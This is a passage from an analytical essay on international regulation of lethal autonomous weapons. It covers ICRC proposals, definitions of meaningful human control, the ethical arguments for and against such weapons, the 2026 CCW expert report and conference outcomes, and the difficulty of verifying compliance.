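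A weapon that finds its own target, like the Harpy, can still be predictable in this sense, because its crew can know what kinds of object it might attack and choose an area that contains few others. A weapon that kept learning during its mission would be much harder to predict, because its behaviour could come to differ from what testers had seen.

The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes wording for two of these rules. One would prohibit autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", which is close to the legal definition of an anti-personnel mine. The other would restrict other autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military "by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. A bus may be a lawful target while it carries soldiers,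 but it becomes a civilian bus again when they get off, and a weapon that only recognises buses would not detect the change.

The table applies the two tiers to three weapons.

| Question | Ship's missile defence | Anti-radar munition | Anti-personnel drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it attack? | Incoming missiles | Military radars | People who look like fighters |
| Can users foresee and limit its effects? | Yes, if they know where friendly and civilian aircraft are | Yes, if it can tell military radars from civilian ones | Rarely, because fighters may surrender or be too badly hurt to fight |
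| Where may it operate? | In the airspace around the ship | In a small area with few civilians | Nowhere |
| For how long? | While missiles threaten the ship | Much less than the nine hours a Harpy can fly | Not at all |
| What supervision does it need? | A sailor who can stop it | A link for calling it off, or a timer that ends the mission | Does not apply |
| Result | Restricted | Restricted | Banned |

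The limit on duration matters most for the anti-radar munition. Suppose a commander checks that no civilians are near any radar in the area, and each hour there is a 5% chance that this stops being true. The chance that the check is out of date is 2.5% after half an hour and 37% after nine hours, even though the munition works equally well throughout.

The ban on autonomous anti-personnel drones would apply even if a commander was sure no civilians were present, so it is stricter than Nasu's advice on the Kargu-2. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not seriously endanger people the law protects. It also fears that police forces and criminals would acquire them. A drone whose pilot chooses each person to attack would remain legal, since it is not autonomous.

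The two ICRC rules depend on each other. An army could try to evade a ban on targeting people by programming its drones to attack motorcycles, which would in effect target the riders. The second rule would prevent this, because a motorcycle is not military by nature.

### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British advocacy group, which in 2013 called for such control over individual attacks. The group later named three requirements. The people responsible must have adequate information about the target, the surroundings and the weapon's likely effects. A person must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

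The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the phrase a more general definition in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They set two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system must respond to the moral reasons that matter to the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing:** it must be possible to trace the outcome back to at least one person who understands what the system can do and accepts moral responsibility for its use.

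By this definition, pressing a button is neither necessary nor sufficient for control. If the officers' account of Lavender is right, the system failed the tracking condition even though an officer approved each name, because a man's score could rise when he changed his address, which is no reason to kill him. In Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown, tracing failed because the officer who ordered the launchers to ready did not understand that one would fire. A ship's gun that fires by itself may meet both conditions, provided that it responds only to missiles and the captain understands its limits.

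The US standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" differs mainly in setting no minimum. Article 36 calls for control over each attack, while judgment about the whole operation can satisfy the US standard. In Horowitz's example, a pilot fires a missile into a jammed area, where it finds an aircraft for itself. This could meet the US standard but would probably fail Article 36's test if the pilot knew nothing about the particular aircraft. The philosophers' test might allow it if the missile could reliably recognise enemy aircraft and the pilot understood when it would fail.

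The definitions of "meaningful" are useful because they focus on what people know, but what counts as "adequate" information and "relevant" reasons still needs to be specified for each weapon. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) also treats users' understanding of how a system works as a key component of meaningful control.

Diplomats have avoided choosing between "judgement" and "control". The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' draft of December 2025, uses both words in the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It would limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. But it does not always require supervision, because a weapon that destroys or deactivates itself could comply without a radio link. The draft words most of these measures as things states "should" do.

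### Can machines apply the law of war?

One argument for a ban has three premises:

1. The duties of distinction and proportionality require judgments about context, such as whether the expected civilian deaths would be excessive.
2. Software cannot make those judgments.
3. Whoever or whatever selects the target must make them.

If all three are true, software may not select targets.

The premise that software cannot make these judgments is true of proportionality today, but distinction is much easier with some targets than with others. The claim that whatever selects the target must make the judgment is weaker still. The December draft states that the law imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". A commander can therefore make the judgment before launch, as Nasu argues. This reply works for a few minutes of missile defence at sea but not for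 a drone that searches a town for hours, so the argument supports limits on time and place better than it supports a total ban.

### Can anyone fairly be held responsible?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known argument about responsibility in *Killer Robots* (2007):

1. Killing in war is permissible only if we can fairly hold someone responsible for the deaths.
2. We cannot fairly blame the programmers for a choice they could not predict, especially if they had warned that the machine might make mistakes.
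3. We cannot fairly blame the commander for a choice the machine made and the commander could not control.
4. We cannot hold the machine responsible, because it cannot suffer and so we cannot punish it.

Sparrow concludes that using such a weapon is wrong.

The usual reply to Sparrow is that a commander who releases a weapon knowing that nobody can predict its targets has taken a reckless risk and can fairly be held responsible, much like someone who fires blindly into a crowd. If a well-tested weapon fails in a way nobody could have foreseen, there may be nobody to blame, but the same is true when the steering of an ordinary bomb fails. Requiring someone to blame for every death would rule out many weapons that Sparrow does not mean to ban.

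War crimes usually require intent or knowledge, so a court might acquit a commander who was only careless. Under the December draft, people remain responsible "at all times", but the draft does not specify who is responsible or lower the standard of proof. Human approval does not solve this problem, because a person who carelessly approves a strike may also escape conviction.

### Does a machine's decision violate dignity?

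Peter Asaro, in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012), and Christof Heyns, in his 2013 report to the UN, argue that it is wrong to kill people unless another human being has considered the reasons for and against their deaths. Software can compare a person with a target profile, but it does not understand what death is and cannot consider reasons. They conclude that letting a machine decide to kill people violates those people's dignity, even if they are lawful targets and the machine makes no mistakes.

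Critics reply that armies already kill people whom nobody has considered individually. An artillery crew that shells a trench doesn't deliberate about each soldier in it, and being killed by a shell is no more dignified than being killed by an autonomous weapon. Asaro and Heyns could answer that the crew considers the attack as a whole. But so does a commander who releases an autonomous drone against the same trench, so the difference is too small to support their argument. The most defensible difference is that the drone singles out an individual and no person considers that choice.

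Tests can't settle whether this matters more than accuracy, because that is a moral question. A soldier might reasonably prefer a less dignified weapon that was less likely to kill him after he had surrendered. The argument also barely applies to weapons that attack missiles or empty radar sites, so it supports the ban on anti-personnel weapons but not a ban on autonomy in general.

### Might machines make fewer mistakes?

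The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that robots might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. In a 2006 US Army survey in Iraq, about one in ten soldiers and marines reported mistreating civilians. Soldiers break the law partly out of fear, anger and the wish for revenge. A robot has none of these emotions and need not protect itself, so it can hold fire until a person is clearly hostile. If robots did come to obey the law better, Arkin thinks, armed forces would have a moral reason to use them.

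The claims about soldiers are well supported, but the conclusion depends on a comparison that nobody has published for close combat. A robot also doesn't have to be autonomous to have the advantage of not needing to protect itself. The operator of a remotely steered robot is not in danger from the person on the screen, so the operator can wait too.

Machines may also make many mistakes at once. Suppose 1,000 soldiers each have a 1% chance of shooting the wrong person, which gives an average of ten wrongful shootings. Suppose also that 1,000 drones share the same software, which has a 0.5% chance of containing a fault that makes every drone attack the wrong person. The drones' average is only five, but the actual number would be either zero or 1,000. A fair comparison of soldiers and drones has to include the worst case as well as the average.

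### Does existing law suffice?

The United States and Russia say that existing law is enough, according to ThePrint. They argue that the law of war already applies to every weapon and forbids indiscriminate attacks, so a new treaty would either repeat existing law or needlessly restrict useful weapons. Russia told a meeting in September 2026 that autonomous weapons had big advantages for complying with the law, and that each state should choose its own forms of human control (the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine-made transcript).

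Existing law forbids attacks on civilians, but it does not specify how long a weapon may search or what its operator must know. It also does not bind all states equally. Turkey, for example, is not a party to Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that contains many of the detailed rules on attacks. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey said that accepting the experts' text did not mean accepting its rules as settled law for all states. States also did not find the existing rules easy to write down, which suggests that the rules are less clear than their defenders say.

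### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The experts met for 30 days over three years and adopted their report by consensus on 4 September. The report requires "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with the law, and covers risk reduction and accountability. It also contains the group's first agreed definition of these weapons, which the United States singled out for praise. In *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Liu (2025) had listed the definition and human control as the main disagreements, and doubted that the group would resolve them.

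The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained that the definition depends on what a system "is capable of", whatever its designers intended. An Altius that can choose targets would therefore count as autonomous however its users operate it, unlike under the US directive. He also said that a weapon falls outside the definition if people have determined the specific group of targets themselves, such as a particular formation. This closely resembles the US exception and leaves the same doubt about tanks that scatter after launch. His explanation is on record but is not part of the definition.

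The group paid for consensus with substantial cuts:

- **Unpredictable weapons:** the December draft prohibited using weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit. Brazil complained that the final report no longer recognised this prohibition.
- **Reliability and records:** Brazil and Cuba said that the report had lost its references to predictability, reliability and traceability.
- **Manufacture and transfer:** the chair removed a paragraph on making and selling unlawful weapons. Some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, and he thought that "should" would weaken existing duties, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).
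- **Modified weapons:** the United States and France both said that the group had not settled how states should review weapons after changes.

The July draft had already dropped the rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, the ICRC reported, and it contained no ban on targeting people. The remaining first tier therefore mostly restated existing law. Austria blamed "a few delegations" for fundamental last-minute changes. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch still judged the text a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations.

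### The November conference

The conference that received this report ended early on 21 November after overnight talks (Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The 128 parties decide by consensus, so any of them can block a proposal. Jurist reports that the United States and Russia opposed a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The compromise gives the experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument. They will then recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

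The table combines Jurist's account of November with what delegations said at the preparatory meeting in September.

| Country or group | Position |
|---|---|
| United States | Favours voluntary norms. In September it wanted several more years of expert work on how existing law applies. |
| Russia | Considers existing law sufficient. It supported further discussion in the CCW but raised procedural objections in November. |
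| China | Supports developing rules and asked for a "mutually acceptable" mandate, without calling for a binding treaty in September. |
| Britain | Wanted a new mandate that could command broad support, and did not commit itself to a treaty. |
| France | Was open to negotiating an instrument but ready to accept less for the sake of consensus. |
| Germany | Wanted to deepen work on "a meaningful instrument", without specifying its legal force. |
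| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Led the call for a legally binding protocol. |

In a 2022 working paper, China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and listed five characteristics of them, including that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started and that it kills indiscriminately. If a weapon must have all five to be banned, the ban would cover hardly anything an army would want to build.

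Support for negotiations has grown quickly. In September 2025, 42 countries said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. By August 2026 there were more than 70, including 66 parties to the CCW, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). During the conference, the campaign counted 98 countries that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Part of the increase from 70 to 98 comes from this looser criterion.

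Under the consensus rule, a large coalition can make it more embarrassing for a country to refuse a proposal, but it can't outvote that country. Geith (2026), in *Lowest Common Denominator*, found that several great powers consistently opposed new regulations, while weaker states formed coalitions to gain influence. Together, these patterns hindered the exchange of concessions that consensus bargaining normally relies on.

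Deciding last whether the text will be legally binding may help the drafters, because opponents of a treaty can discuss the substance without committing themselves to one. It also makes every clause harder to negotiate, because negotiators will not know how much they are conceding. The United States, for example, might accept a strict limit on search time in a voluntary text but reject it in a treaty.

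### Could anyone verify compliance?

A rule requiring human control would be hard to verify, because a drone that waits for an operator's approval may need only a small software change to attack without it. The owner could make that change hours after an inspection. Satellites can be used to count missile silos, but not to check a drone's software.

The chair's focus on capability helps a little, because a government could not exclude a drone that can already select targets by promising to use it differently. But an update can add that capability to a drone that lacks it, and the experts failed to agree on when states should review modified weapons. Even the December draft left those reviews to each state. Outside inspectors would need access that governments are reluctant to give, and Turkey insisted that nothing in the September report should require it to share source code or training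 data.

Checking attacks afterwards is more promising than inspecting weapons in advance. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), by Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, proposes a way to do this. The armed forces would record the sensor data and the operator's commands for each attack and keep the record secret. They would calculate a short code from it, called a cryptographic hash, and deposit the code with an international body. The code reveals nothing about the record, but any later change to the record would produce a different code. If someone alleged a violation, inspectors could ask for the original record and check that it matched the code.

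Inspectors could check a random sample of records instead of reading them all. If 5% of a country's drone strikes had lacked the required approval, a random sample of 59 strikes would have a 95% chance of including at least one of the unapproved ones. This works only if the country has recorded all its strikes honestly. Inspectors could look for missing records by comparing the list with videos and wreckage, but they might not notice a record that someone had faked before depositing the code. They would also need to see how long each approval took and what the operator saw, or a 20-second approval would pass inspection.

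Such a system could expose violations after a war or reassure allies during one, but it could not guarantee that an enemy's drones would continue to require human approval. A country that fears an enemy will suddenly drop that requirement will want to keep the option of doing the same, particularly if its own drones are losing their radio links.

### A treaty without the main military powers

Supporters of a binding treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW among willing states, as governments did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Singapore warned in September that a binding instrument would "hardly be considered effective" if the states with significant capabilities stayed out. The United States, Turkey and Russia, where the Altius, the Kargu-2 and the V2U respectively come from, all opposed a binding treaty in 2026.

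The mine treaty gives some support to each side. The United States, Russia and China never joined, yet the open trade in anti-personnel mines almost ended, and the United States gave up most uses of them for years. But Russia has used mines extensively in Ukraine, and over the winter of 2025–26 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the treaty because they feared a Russian attack. States that feel threatened may also leave a treaty on autonomous weapons, especially if it prevents their drones from fighting when communications are jammed.

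A treaty among willing states would still bind their forces and could stop their companies from exporting banned weapons or parts. It could also complicate joint operations with the United States, which would therefore have reason to care about the treaty's wording even without joining. These effects would be greatest for a clear rule, such as the ban on targeting people, because members would disagree about what a general duty of meaningful control required.

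The CCW can produce a ban that includes the great powers. In 1995 its parties banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them widely, and the United States, Russia and China all joined. Those lasers offered armies little that other weapons did not, whereas a drone that can choose targets when its link fails offers a great deal. The two-year talks are therefore more likely to persuade the great powers to ban autonomous weapons that target people, where the legal risks are greatest, than those that target tanks, ships and radars. Even this narrower ban would require the United States and Russia to accept a prohibition that was not in the experts' September text.
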